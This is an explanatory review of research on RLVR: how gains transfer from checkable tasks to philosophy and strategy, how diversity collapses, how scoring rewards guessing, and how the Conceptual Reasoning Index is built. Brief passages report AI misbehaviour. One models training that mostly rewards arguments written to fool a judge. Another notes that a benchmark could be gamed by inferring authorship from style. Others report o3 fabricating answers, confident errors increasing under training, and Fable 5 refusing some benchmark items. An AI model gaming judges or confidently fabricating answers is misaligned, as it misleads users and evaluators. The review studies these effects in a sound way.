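The advantage clearly lasted through post-training, but whether it grew depends on the test. The gap halved in mathematics, where the better model had little room left to improve. It more than tripled on exam questions, partly because the baseline got worse.

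Mid-training can provide some of the same preparation. When Zhang, Neubig and Yue split a fixed amount of computing power between mid-training and reinforcement learning, the combination beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 points on their hardest problems. Mid-training with a little reinforcement learning worked best on problems slightly harder than those in pretraining, and the hardest problems needed a larger share of reinforcement learning.

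### New abilities or more reliable ones?

How much credit pretraining deserves depends partly on whether RLVR adds abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable, which is disputed. If RLVR only improves reliability, base models must already have most of the advantage in mathematics over fuzzy tasks.

The evidence that base models often catch up over many attempts supports the reliability view. On this view, reinforcement learning "sharpens" a model, making its likely answers likelier and its unlikely ones rarer. One way to do this without any training is to raise each answer's probability to a power α and rescale:

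sharpened pᵢ = pᵢ^α / Σⱼ pⱼ^α

Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With α = 4, these become about 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02. This makes the model much more reliable if the first answer is correct, but worse if the second is.

Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that the difficulty of the problems could explain much of the disagreement. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, which pretraining had covered, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, because the base model already solved nearly all of them within 128 attempts. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model solved only occasionally, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 by up to 42 points. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too easy or much too hard. Studies that found no new abilities had mostly used ordinary mathematics and code, which pretraining covers well, while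 those that found new abilities had mostly used unfamiliar synthetic tasks.

The order of training may matter too. When Bansal and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose on GSM8K. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. Fine-tuning had already widened the range of problems the model could solve, which left less for reinforcement learning to add.

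However, 32 attempts can't show that an ability is new. A model with a success rate of 0.001 has only a 3% chance of solving a problem in 32 attempts but a 63% chance in 1,000. But *Primitives and Paths* (2026) warns that very large numbers of attempts can produce correct answers by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts.

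Shen and colleagues used chess to look at individual moves instead. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong move that the model already favoured. These effects partly cancelled out, and pass@16 hardly changed or fell slightly for all but the smallest model.

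Whether making a rare move more likely counts as adding a new ability depends partly on how ability is defined. A model that gives a move a probability of 4% would almost certainly play it at least once in 128 attempts. If ability means anything a model can ever do, the model already had this one, though someone choosing a model to play a single game would reasonably disagree.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured how many of a model's choices RLVR has to change. On 120 AIME problems, RLVR raised a 4-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then had the base model write the solutions, but inserted the RLVR-trained model's choice wherever the two models preferred different next tokens. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens and raised the base model's score to 18.4%. Making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model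 usually did, alone raised its score to 13.2%.

These few tokens had a large effect because the base model continued from each one, and its solutions became almost twice as long. The base model could evidently write most of the reasoning itself, but it failed to make the right choices at the important points. When the team kept the opening word but used the base model's preferred token at each point of disagreement, the score reached only 14.7%. Sharpening the base model with α = 4 didn't consistently raise scores on these problems, although it helped a little on easier ones.

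Rewards can extend what a model does by strengthening and combining things it already does occasionally. The lead in mathematics therefore comes from both pretraining and RLVR.

### If fuzzy skills follow the same pattern

If philosophy and strategy work the same way, a shortage of good arguments in the pretraining data makes the base model worse at arguing and also reduces what later training can add. Better grading would then help less than developers might hope, because models would seldom write an argument that deserved a high grade. The lack of a way to check answers would be only part of the reason reinforcement learning has improved models so little in these subjects.

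It is unclear whether current models' pretraining data contains enough philosophy to meet the exposure threshold. If philosophy makes up 0.1% of general web text, Olmo 3's and MAI-Base-1's pretraining data would each contain roughly 4.5 billion tokens of it, or about 0.08% and 0.015% of their totals. Both shares are below the one at which reinforcement learning failed in the experiment with word problems. But 1% of the corpus in that experiment was only about 100 million tokens, so if the amount matters more than the share, both models' data contains plenty of philosophy.

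It is also unclear what a model would need exposure to. In the word problems, the ingredients were addition, subtraction and a few other operations, and the researchers knew exactly how often each appeared. Nobody has a similar list for philosophy. If the main ingredients are noticing contradictions and thinking of exceptions, and these skills carry over between subjects, a model can learn them from law, mathematics and everyday arguments. Judging which of several considerations matters most may be harder to learn, because writers often state their conclusion without explaining how they weighed the considerations.

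These experiments can't show whether the pattern holds for fuzzy skills, because all of them used rewards and tests with known answers. The closest thing to a fuzzy measure is the average on four tests of common sense, logic and reading in *Front-Loading Reasoning*, but they too are multiple choice. After pretraining, reasoning data had raised that average only from 75.6 to 76.8, and the paper doesn't report it after reinforcement learning. The models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters.

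Developers might try to reward the individual steps of an argument, since people can often judge these better than the conclusion. Zhang, Neubig and Yue found that rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers raised pass@1 on their hardest problems from 5.6% to 9.9%. But their program had generated each problem together with a complete list of the correct steps, which a philosophical argument doesn't come with.

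Rare success would cause a different problem if a human or an AI judge replaced the automatic check. A judge gives some arguments higher marks than others even if all of them are bad, so the model would nearly always have something to learn from, but it might learn the wrong thing. Suppose a judge recognises every excellent argument but also mistakes 1% of the others for excellent ones. If 10% of a model's arguments are excellent, about 92% of the rewards go to arguments that deserve them. If only 0.1% are excellent, about 9% do, and the other 91% train the model to write arguments that fool the judge.

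## Whether training on checkable tasks helps or harms other reasoning

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked in *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026* (2025) how far gains on tasks that a computer can grade would carry over to other tasks. If they carry over fully, developers can keep applying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) to mathematics and code, and models will also get better at philosophy and strategy. Otherwise, each subject needs its own training.

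Toner expected some spillover, because models seem to learn general habits from mathematics and code, such as splitting a problem into parts and backtracking after a mistake. Toner's best guess was that developers would learn to grade a few more subjects automatically, and that models would then need only hundreds or thousands of hand-picked examples to do very well in many others.

Later experiments show that RLVR in one subject often raises scores in others, although most of the tests have answer keys. RLVR can also make a model's answers less varied and encourage it to guess, and both effects could matter more in philosophy than in mathematics.

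### How much of a gain transfers

A simple measure of spillover is the transfer ratio:

transfer ratio = average gain on untrained tasks / average gain on trained tasks

At 100%, the untrained tasks improved as much as the trained ones. A negative ratio means that they got worse.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-14B-Base, a base model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters. They used only mathematics problems. Their scores give these ratios, with gains in percentage points:

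| Group of tests | Average gain | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (trained) | 26.2 | |
| Other reasoning: science, code, medicine, planning | 20.8 | 80% |
| Other reasoning without the planning test | 9.5 | 36% |
| Tests that need little reasoning, such as following instructions | 7.6 | 29% |

The figure of 80% depends heavily on the planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) later trained the same base model on mathematics problems from the same collection. The model scored 54.3% on ACPBench before training and 66.1% afterwards. Most of the original jump therefore probably came from how the first team tested the untrained model, which may, for example, have given correct answers in a form that the scoring program could not read.

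The ratio also varies between models. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues' experiments, it was about 23% for Qwen on five tests of knowledge and planning. With the same training problems, it was about −17% for Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model that had already been post-trained. Gemma gained only 2.2 points in mathematics, which makes its ratio unreliable, but the two models' scores clearly moved in opposite directions on several tests. Planning scores rose by 11.8 points for Qwen and fell by 4.3 for Gemma, while scores on a test of software tool use fell by 8.2 for Qwen and rose by 9.3 for Gemma.

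The training method also matters. When Huan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen on a larger model's worked solutions to the mathematics problems, its average score on the tests that need little reasoning fell from 45.7 to 21.1. Reinforcement learning on the same problems raised it to 53.2. So when a model gets worse at other tasks after training on mathematics, the cause may be the training method rather than the subject.

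### Which subjects help each other

Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on mathematics, code or logic puzzles and tested it on all three. The changes in its average scores, in percentage points, were:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Code | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+25.0** | −3.2 | +13.4 |
| Code | −3.3 | **+6.5** | +13.5 |
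| Puzzles | +7.0 | +3.9 | **+52.9** |

Code training hurt the model's performance in mathematics, and the team traced this partly to format. After learning to write programs in a rigid layout, the model formatted other answers in ways the scoring program couldn't read. In a version of the model that had already learned to follow instructions, code training instead raised the score on the MATH500 competition problems from 69% to 72%.

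Training on puzzles helped with mathematics, but its effect on code depended on the type of puzzle. Training only on "knights and knaves" puzzles, in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth, lowered the average code score from 67.5 to 56.1. Training only on grid puzzles left the score almost unchanged, and training on both types raised it to 71.4.

Some of the gains on puzzles may also come from learning the answer format. The untrained model solved 0.3% of the puzzles in one test, and every kind of training raised that to between 18% and 35%. Code training raised it to 31.2%, nearly as high as training on similar grid puzzles did. The model probably lacked something basic, such as a way to present a finished grid, which it could learn from almost any training that required a set answer format. Scores can also depend heavily on the prompt template. After puzzle training,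 the instruction-following version scored 73.2% on MATH500 with the template used in its training, but 1.8% with Qwen's usual one.

#### Do subjects common in pretraining gain more?

*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six subjects, with 3,000 training problems in each. Models got better at mathematics, code and science when they trained on other subjects. They improved little at logic puzzles, predicting what a program will output and answering questions about tables unless they trained on those tasks. The pattern was similar in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters.

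The team suggest that mathematics, code and science are common in pretraining data, so the models already have the relevant skills and almost any reasoning practice brings them out. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, offer the same explanation for a similar pattern in Qwen3-4B-Base. They trained it on 5,000 problems from one subject at a time and recorded these gains:

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Other puzzles |
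|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | **+25.7** | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | **+27.3** | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | **+76.6** | +3.4 |
| Other puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | **+26.7** |

Training on logic improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics improved logic only a little. If exposure in pretraining explains this difference, RLVR in mathematics would probably do little to improve reasoning in philosophy, which is rare in pretraining data.

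However, these starting scores are suspiciously low. The science test, GPQA, has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%, but the model started at 8% to 11% and reached only 19.6% after mathematics training. On MATH500 it started at 36% to 42%, although other researchers measured the same untrained model at 71.6%. Much of the gain in mathematics could therefore come from learning to finish an answer and present it properly, which training on any of the four subjects could teach.

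Logic may have gained little because the tests were hard rather than because logic was rare in pretraining. Cheng, Hao and colleagues found that training on other subjects helped with easier mathematics and code but much less with the hardest problems in both. Neither team varied the pretraining data or measured how much of each subject it contained.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) found a different pattern when it compared the directions in which training on each subject changes a model's parameters. The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite, and it was negative between mathematics or code and almost every other subject. The paper suggests that base models have already practised mathematics and code so much that further training mainly refines specialised skills. By contrast, *Non-vacuous Generalization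 Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calculated how well finished models could be guaranteed to do in other subjects, and mathematics was the strongest of its four training subjects. Both results could be true if a model first learns general habits from mathematics and later learns more specialised ones.

Harder training problems might make the specialisation worse. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues replaced a mixture of mathematics problems with mainly difficult ones, the model's score on a hard mathematics competition rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on HumanEval, a set of fairly easy programming tasks, fell from 82.3% to 73.1%.

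Mixing subjects often prevents such losses. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science scored 38.3% in science, but its score fell to 25.4% after it was then trained on mathematics. Training on mathematics, science and logic together gave 40.0% in science and 95.4% in logic. Both scores were higher than those from training on the subject alone, though the mathematics score was about 2 points lower. Developers can only include subjects they know how to reward, so mixing doesn't directly protect reasoning in philosophy.

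### When nobody can check the answer

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured how RLVR affects open-ended responses. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts at a time, changing either the prompts or the reward. The rewards came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model trained on human preferences.

Two of their tests, AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, consist of open-ended requests. Another language model compares each response with one from a reference model, and the score is the percentage of comparisons won:

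| Training | MATH500 | HumanEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked answers | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Chat prompts, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

RLVR in mathematics clearly helped with open-ended requests. The transfer ratio from MATH500 to AlpacaEval 2 would be 25.6/8.2, or 312%, but this means little, because a point on one test is not worth the same as a point on the other. A fairer measure is how much of the gain from direct training the model got from indirect training:

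- On AlpacaEval 2, mathematics with checked answers gave 25.6 of the 56.9 points that chat training gave, or 45%.
- On Arena-Hard, it gave 37.7 of 52.9 points, or 71%.
- In the other direction, chat training gave 7.6 of the 8.2 points that mathematics training gave on MATH500, or 93%.

Training on open-ended requests therefore improved mathematics nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but the reverse was not true. An 8-billion-parameter model showed a similar pattern. Using more checkable questions did not close the gap either. Another group's model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many subjects, scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2.

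This is the best evidence so far that RLVR can improve fuzzy skills, but we can infer little from it about philosophy. The base model had not been taught to answer requests, so part of its improvement probably came from learning to give a complete response. The judge and the reward model may also give high scores to the same style of writing, which would exaggerate the advantage of chat training. With a second judge, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the chat-trained model still scored higher, but by a smaller margin (21.9 against 8.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and 40.5 against 32.8 on Arena-Hard).

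Yin and colleagues also found a possible harm. When they applied RLVR in mathematics after chat training, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 52.2. The Arena-Hard score didn't fall, so this was not a general decline in quality.

For strategic reasoning, the closest evidence comes from *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model in six simulated social settings. Training the model to haggle in one marketplace raised its score in another from 0.174 to 0.491, but training it to arrange calendars made it much worse at haggling and at negotiating over a job. Skill carried over mainly between tasks with a similar structure, even though all the tasks involved another party with its own interests.

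### Does strong reasoning need training on the topic?

Participants in online forums disagree about what such results mean. One view is that pretraining gives a model wide knowledge but only a weak ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. RLVR makes the model reason well about the topics it is trained on, but on sufficiently unfamiliar problems it reasons only as well as it did after pretraining. On this view, models would become good at strategy only if developers found a way to train strategy with RLVR, or if better pretraining improved how models reason about unfamiliar problems.

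People on the other side reply that pretraining supplies most of the parts of intelligence and that RLVR teaches a model to use them properly. The model learns to break down a task, check its own work and recognise which of its methods are reliable, which should help with any long task. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, it completes a 5-step task 77% of the time but a 50-step task only 8% of the time. At 99% per step, the figures are 95% and 61%.

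The experiments support parts of both views. A model trained on mathematics solved only about 30% of Yang and colleagues' logic problems, while one trained on logic solved almost 98%, so training on mathematics had not given the first model a general ability to reason through such problems. But Yin and colleagues' model improved a lot at programming after training on mathematics, so RLVR can affect skills outside the topics it trains on.

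The two sides can also agree that transfer occurs but disagree about how much. One participant guessed that the transfer ratio to uncheckable tasks was below 10%. Another guessed that a model would need perhaps 3 to 10 times as many checkable problems as closely related uncheckable ones to make the same progress. Even at a ratio of 10%, the gains could become substantial if developers kept increasing RLVR, although the returns would probably diminish.

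Outsiders can't settle the argument by watching commercial models, because they don't know which tasks developers trained them on. For example, Anthropic's Claude models improved at playing Pokémon games. A sceptic had suspected that developers train on any benchmark that gets much attention, but according to the public stream of Claude's play, Claude had never trained on any Pokémon games. Even if that is true, training on other games could explain the improvement.

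### Fewer distinct ideas

RLVR could make a model more accurate but worse at philosophy if it makes the model's answers all alike. A mathematician needs only one correct proof, but a philosopher looking for a new way to frame a question benefits from many different attempts.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, traced variety through the training of Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter models. They had each model answer every prompt 16 times, turned the answers into vectors that represent their meaning, and measured the average distance between pairs. On 15 tasks, the changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's variety, were:

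| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference training | RLVR | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruction-following model | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RLVR applied directly to the base model | | | −7 | 93% |

Fine-tuning caused most of the loss of variety in these models, and RLVR caused little of it. Preference training reduced the instruction-following model's variety by a further 23%. RLVR may still have contributed indirectly, because the reasoning model learned from about 2.3 million worked answers by two other reasoning models, and RLVR may have reduced the variety of those models. A model that imitates only two others has few styles of thinking to copy.

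Other models lose variety during RLVR too. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measured variety by how surprising each new response is, given the earlier ones. In OLMo-2-7B, variety fell after fine-tuning, again after preference training, and again after RLVR.

When a model stops making mistakes, it gives fewer different answers, so some loss of variety is harmless. Karouzos and colleagues separated out this effect on tasks with checkable answers by comparing only the correct ones. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the drop in variety remained, and on a programming test, 38% remained. They could not do this for philosophy, because nobody can say which answers are correct.

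On prompts about contested values, the reasoning model lost 78% of its variety. But its answers still often contradicted one another, so they may have expressed different opinions in similar words, or the model may have been inconsistent. In creative writing, the base model's 16 stories were about as varied as 6.9 completely different stories, while the trained models' stories were about as varied as 2.6. But a judging model preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. The model trained only with RLVR kept nearly all its variety, but its stories were no better than the base model's.

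Cheng, Huang and colleagues came closer to counting ideas by using a language model to sort solutions by strategy. Trying every possibility and using an algebraic shortcut, for example, counted as different strategies. Across 240 questions with 16 attempts each, RLVR in mathematics reduced the average number of strategies per question from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the base model used three strategies, but after training all 16 attempts used the same one.

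The narrowing was not complete, since about 13% of the trained model's attempts used a strategy that had not appeared in the base model's 16 attempts at that question. Using fewer strategies also does not necessarily mean solving fewer problems. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, also found that RLVR increased the share of school-level word problems that a small model could solve within 256 attempts, from 94.5% to 96.9%.

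Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain how the same training can help one task and harm another. In their simplified mathematical model, an answer has two steps: the model first picks a strategy and then carries it out. With one training problem and two strategies, the odds of picking the first strategy on a new problem change as follows:

new odds = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)ᶜ

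The exponent c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose one strategy is to accept a question's premise and work towards an answer, and the other is to challenge the premise. If training shifts the odds on a mathematics problem from 1:1 to 9:1 in favour of accepting the premise, and a philosophical question has c = 0.5, the odds on that question shift from 1:1 to 3:1. The model then challenges the premise a quarter of the time instead of half the time, which improves its answers if the premise is sound but worsens them if the premise is confused.

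### Rewarded guessing

In the simplest form of RLVR, a correct answer earns 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0. If a model has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average, while saying "I don't know" earns nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models keep making confident false statements because most tests use this kind of scoring. It also argues that some of the errors begin in pretraining, when a model can't distinguish false statements from true ones.

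A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive. If a wrong answer costs w and abstaining earns 0, a model with probability p of being right should guess only if:

p > w / (1 + w)

With a penalty of 3, guessing pays only above 75% confidence.

Several groups have found the expected side effect. For example, *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that reasoning models declined to answer a smaller share of unanswerable questions than the instruction-following models they came from. Letting one reasoning model reason for longer made it more accurate but even less likely to abstain.

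RLVR can also make models overconfident. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), RLVR made an 8-billion-parameter model more accurate at mathematics but also more confident, even when it was wrong. A measure of its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved accuracy more than fine-tuning did but left models overconfident, while fine-tuned models were much better calibrated. The paper attributes the overconfidence to the base model being highly confident in nearly all its attempts, which left few cautious ones for rewards to strengthen.

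Preference training has a similar effect. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed open models through each stage of training and found that both preference training and RLVR increased confident errors, by up to 13.7 times. Preference training may do this because people prefer answers that sound confident.

*The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* cites OpenAI's o3, which fabricated answers to 33% of a set of factual questions about people, compared with 16% for its predecessor, o1. OpenAI may have changed much else between the two models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of RLVR.

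Developers can discourage guessing in RLVR by changing the reward. In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) rewarded a 3-billion-parameter model for correct answers to answerable questions. On unanswerable ones, they rewarded it for declining and saying what information was missing. The model became much better at declining and at identifying the missing information, and it still did well on answerable questions.

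The same remedy would be harder to apply in philosophy. Developers could label "Which moral theory is correct?" as unsettled and penalise a model for answering with certainty. But the model could avoid the penalty by adding "philosophers disagree" to every answer, without weighing the arguments. It also needs to recognise when one side of an open question has the better case, and there is no answer key for how confident it should then be.

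For conceptual work, treating a contested question as settled may be a more serious fault than guessing at facts, and it is less well measured. Pretraining rewards a base model for spreading its probability over the answers that writers give, but RLVR on problems with one right answer gives a model no practice at leaving a question open.

### Would an earlier checkpoint be better at philosophy?

In August 2026, *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* proposed that a checkpoint saved partway through training might do better at philosophy than the finished model, because heavy RLVR may reduce the range of a model's ideas, discourage it from admitting uncertainty and make its writing worse. Worse writing matters least, since formulaic prose can still contain a sound argument, though such prose can also make vague claims harder to notice. If the proposal is right, developers should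 continue training a separate version from the earlier checkpoint and give safety researchers access to it.

The essay also gives the main reply, which is that philosophy takes more than ideas. It also requires holding a long argument together, checking its steps and combining what many authors have written, and RLVR probably builds these skills. An earlier checkpoint might produce a promising objection and then contradict itself three pages later.

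RLVR may also suppress ideas without deleting them. A user can sometimes recover variety by sampling many answers or by asking for several candidates with a probability for each. If that works well enough, there is little reason to give up the finished model's reliability for more variety. Nobody knows how much variety these methods recover, and some stylistic habits return even after a user asks the model to drop them.

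Karouzos and colleagues' results suggest that going back to the checkpoint just before RLVR would restore very little variety. Their instruction-following model had 39% of the base model's variety at that checkpoint and 34% at the end of training, while their reasoning model had less variety before RLVR than after it. Going back to before fine-tuning would restore far more, but base models are hard to use. Applying RLVR directly to the base model kept 93% of the variety and might preserve both ideas and rigour, but this would require a different way of training rather than an earlier checkpoint.

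Different kinds of work may also suit different models. Overconfidence in forecasts is relatively easy to correct afterwards, because researchers can check how often a model's 90% predictions came true on past questions. For conceptual research, the essay suggests using one model to generate ideas and another to criticise them.

To test the proposal, developers would save copies of a model before and after each kind of training and give every copy the same conceptual questions. Trained philosophers would grade the answers without knowing which copy wrote them. They would grade the reasoning more than the verdict, checking whether the model noticed a trap in the question, weighed alternatives and kept track of its uncertainty. A trap question might ask why Gödel proved that arithmetic is inconsistent, which he did not. Researchers could start with forecasting questions whose outcomes are already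 known, using open models available in base, instruction-following and reasoning versions.

The graders would need to judge both a typical answer and the best of many. Suppose an earlier checkpoint's answers average 5 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 1, and the finished model's average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the best of 100 answers will be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 7.5 for the earlier checkpoint and 7.25 for the finished model. The earlier checkpoint would be worse for someone who reads one answer but slightly better for someone who can pick the best of 100, as long as finding it doesn't take more work than writing a good answer.

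Comparing checkpoints would still not show that RLVR was responsible, because the later checkpoint has also had more of other kinds of training. Researchers could start two versions from the same checkpoint, give one RLVR in mathematics and the other the same amount of training on open-ended requests, and compare their philosophical arguments. If only the RLVR version stopped producing objections to premises and new ideas, the case against RLVR would be strong. If its best arguments were at least as original as the other version's and more coherent, the finished model would be the better choice.

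## Benchmarks of conceptual reasoning and their trend

Most training experiments measure skills with tests that have answer keys, so they provide little evidence about conceptual reasoning. Researchers can score conceptual reasoning by comparing a model's judgements with those of experts, checking whether its answers are consistent with each other, or asking questions that have agreed answers within a contested subject.

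The Conceptual Reasoning Index (CRI), which Cooper and colleagues introduced in August 2026, combines all three methods. The team came from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and from Anthropic. The index has three parts:

| Part | What the model has to do | Size | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | Rate critiques the way experts do | 1,461 critiques of 560 texts | 60% | about 85 |
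| ACCoRD | Give probabilities and preferences that fit together | 567 consistency checks | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | Answer multiple-choice questions on decision theory | 407 questions | 20% | about 100 |

Random guessing scores 0. Experts' ratings are noisy, so even a perfect judge of arguments would score only about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore about 0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

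### How LMCA scores an argument

LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation) is an enlarged version of the dataset that Cooper and colleagues described in 2025. Each item consists of a short text that takes a position and a critique of that text. The texts come from books, blogs, students' philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover topics such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Rating a short critique takes about 5 to 15 minutes.

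The argument that derives Bertie's duty to marry from Aunt Dahlia's beliefs shows how the ratings work. Besides the mistaken critique, which finds an "ought" in the first premise, the dataset has one that correctly finds it in the second, that all her beliefs are true. Three experts rated both critiques, and Claude Opus 4 rated the mistaken one:

| Dimension | Mistaken critique: experts | Mistaken critique: Opus 4 | Correct critique: experts |
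|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality: does it attack something important to the text? | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Strength: does the attack succeed? | 0, 0, 0.1 | 0.9 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Correctness: are its claims true? | 0.2, 0, 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Clarity: is its meaning unambiguous? | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 |
| Dead weight: how much is beside the point? | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Single issue: does it stick to one objection? | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
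| Overall | 0, 0, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95, 1, 1 |

Opus 4 agreed with the experts on centrality, clarity, dead weight and single issue, which a reader can judge without deciding whether the objection is right. It differed widely from the experts on the other three criteria, which depend on that decision.

Experts sometimes agree on the overall rating but not on the reasons for it. In another item, a critique argues that approval voting, in which people vote for as many candidates as they like, still forces them to think strategically. Four experts rated its strength from 0.55 to 0.94, but their overall ratings were all between 0.27 and 0.35. The expert who gave the highest rating for strength gave one of the lowest for centrality.

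The LMCA score uses only the overall ratings. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gives the formula:

LMCA score = 100 × correlation between the model's ratings and the experts' average ratings

A correlation doesn't penalise a model for being harsher or more lenient than the experts. If the experts rate three critiques 0, 0.4 and 0.8 and a model rates them 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the correlation is a perfect 1.

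To estimate the ceiling, four to six people independently rated about 50 arguments, then discussed them for a total of 7 to 8 hours. In a simple model where each rating is the critique's true quality plus random error, a ceiling of 0.85 means true quality accounts for about 72% (0.85²) of the variation in ratings and error for the rest.

One researcher, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques, so a model's score depends heavily on how closely its judgement matches one person's. In the 2025 version of the dataset, critiques written by models were disproportionately weak, while long ones written by the researchers were almost always strong. A model could therefore also score well by using style to guess who wrote a critique, without following the argument.

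LMCA also tests only how well models judge arguments. The team can grade new arguments by showing a second model a few rated critiques of the same text and asking it to rate the new one. They report that this is fairly accurate, but the index doesn't include it yet. A model with a high CRI score could therefore be good at judging arguments but poor at coming up with them.

### Consistency and decision theory

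ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) needs no expert opinion on the questions themselves. The researchers put related questions to separate copies of a model and check whether the answers obey a logical rule. One rule is that a claim must be at least as probable as the same claim combined with another:

P(A) ≥ P(A and B)

Suppose a model gives a 30% probability that fish feel pain, but a 40% probability that fish feel pain and catching them is wrong. At least one of its answers must be mistaken, whether or not fish feel pain or catching them is wrong. The full dataset has close to 14,000 such checks, all generated by models. The index uses only the 567 that the researchers reviewed and approved themselves.

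A model can pass every consistency check in ACCoRD and still be wrong. A model that is 90% confident in a moral theory and 10% confident that the theory is false is exactly as consistent as a model with those percentages reversed. ACCoRD can therefore expose poor reasoning but can't show that a model's views are sensible.

DTBench tests decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Its questions involve agents whose behaviour someone can predict, or who interact with near-copies of themselves. The classic case is Newcomb's problem. A predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1 million in a closed box, but only if it predicted that the agent would take the closed box alone. The agent can take either the closed box or both. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction, so if the predictor is right 90% of the time, the expected amounts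 are:

- **closed box only:** 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- **both boxes:** 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

Evidential decision theory therefore recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because the choice can't change what is already inside. Philosophers disagree about which theory is right but agree on what each recommends. Epoch AI explains that DTBench has 407 questions with objectively correct answers and another 130 about a model's attitudes, such as whether it would take only the closed box. The index leaves out the attitude questions.

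Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's 407 questions correctly. Most of the questions are original, so it probably didn't memorise the answers. Text about such problems must also be a tiny part of any pretraining corpus, but models have still learned to apply these theories. LMCA also covers decision theory, yet models remain well below the ceiling on LMCA as a whole. This fits the view that checkable questions are easier for models even within one subject, although the DTBench questions may be easier for other reasons.

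### The score so far

Among the models tested by August 10, 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest CRI score, at 73.6 (±2.1), about 17 points below the estimated ceiling. The results don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November.

Cooper and colleagues found that scores had risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off. They loosely estimate that LMCA scores will start to level off around August 2027. The index may slow down before then, even if the other skills keep improving at the same rate, because DTBench scores are already close to the maximum. If all three parts rise by 10 points a year, the index rises by 10, but once DTBench scores stop rising, the same gains in the other two parts raise it by only 8.

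Fable 5, Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 and Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash each led their company's models on many other benchmarks but not on the CRI. Fable 5's score also partly reflects Opus 5's answers, which the team used wherever Fable 5 refused to respond.

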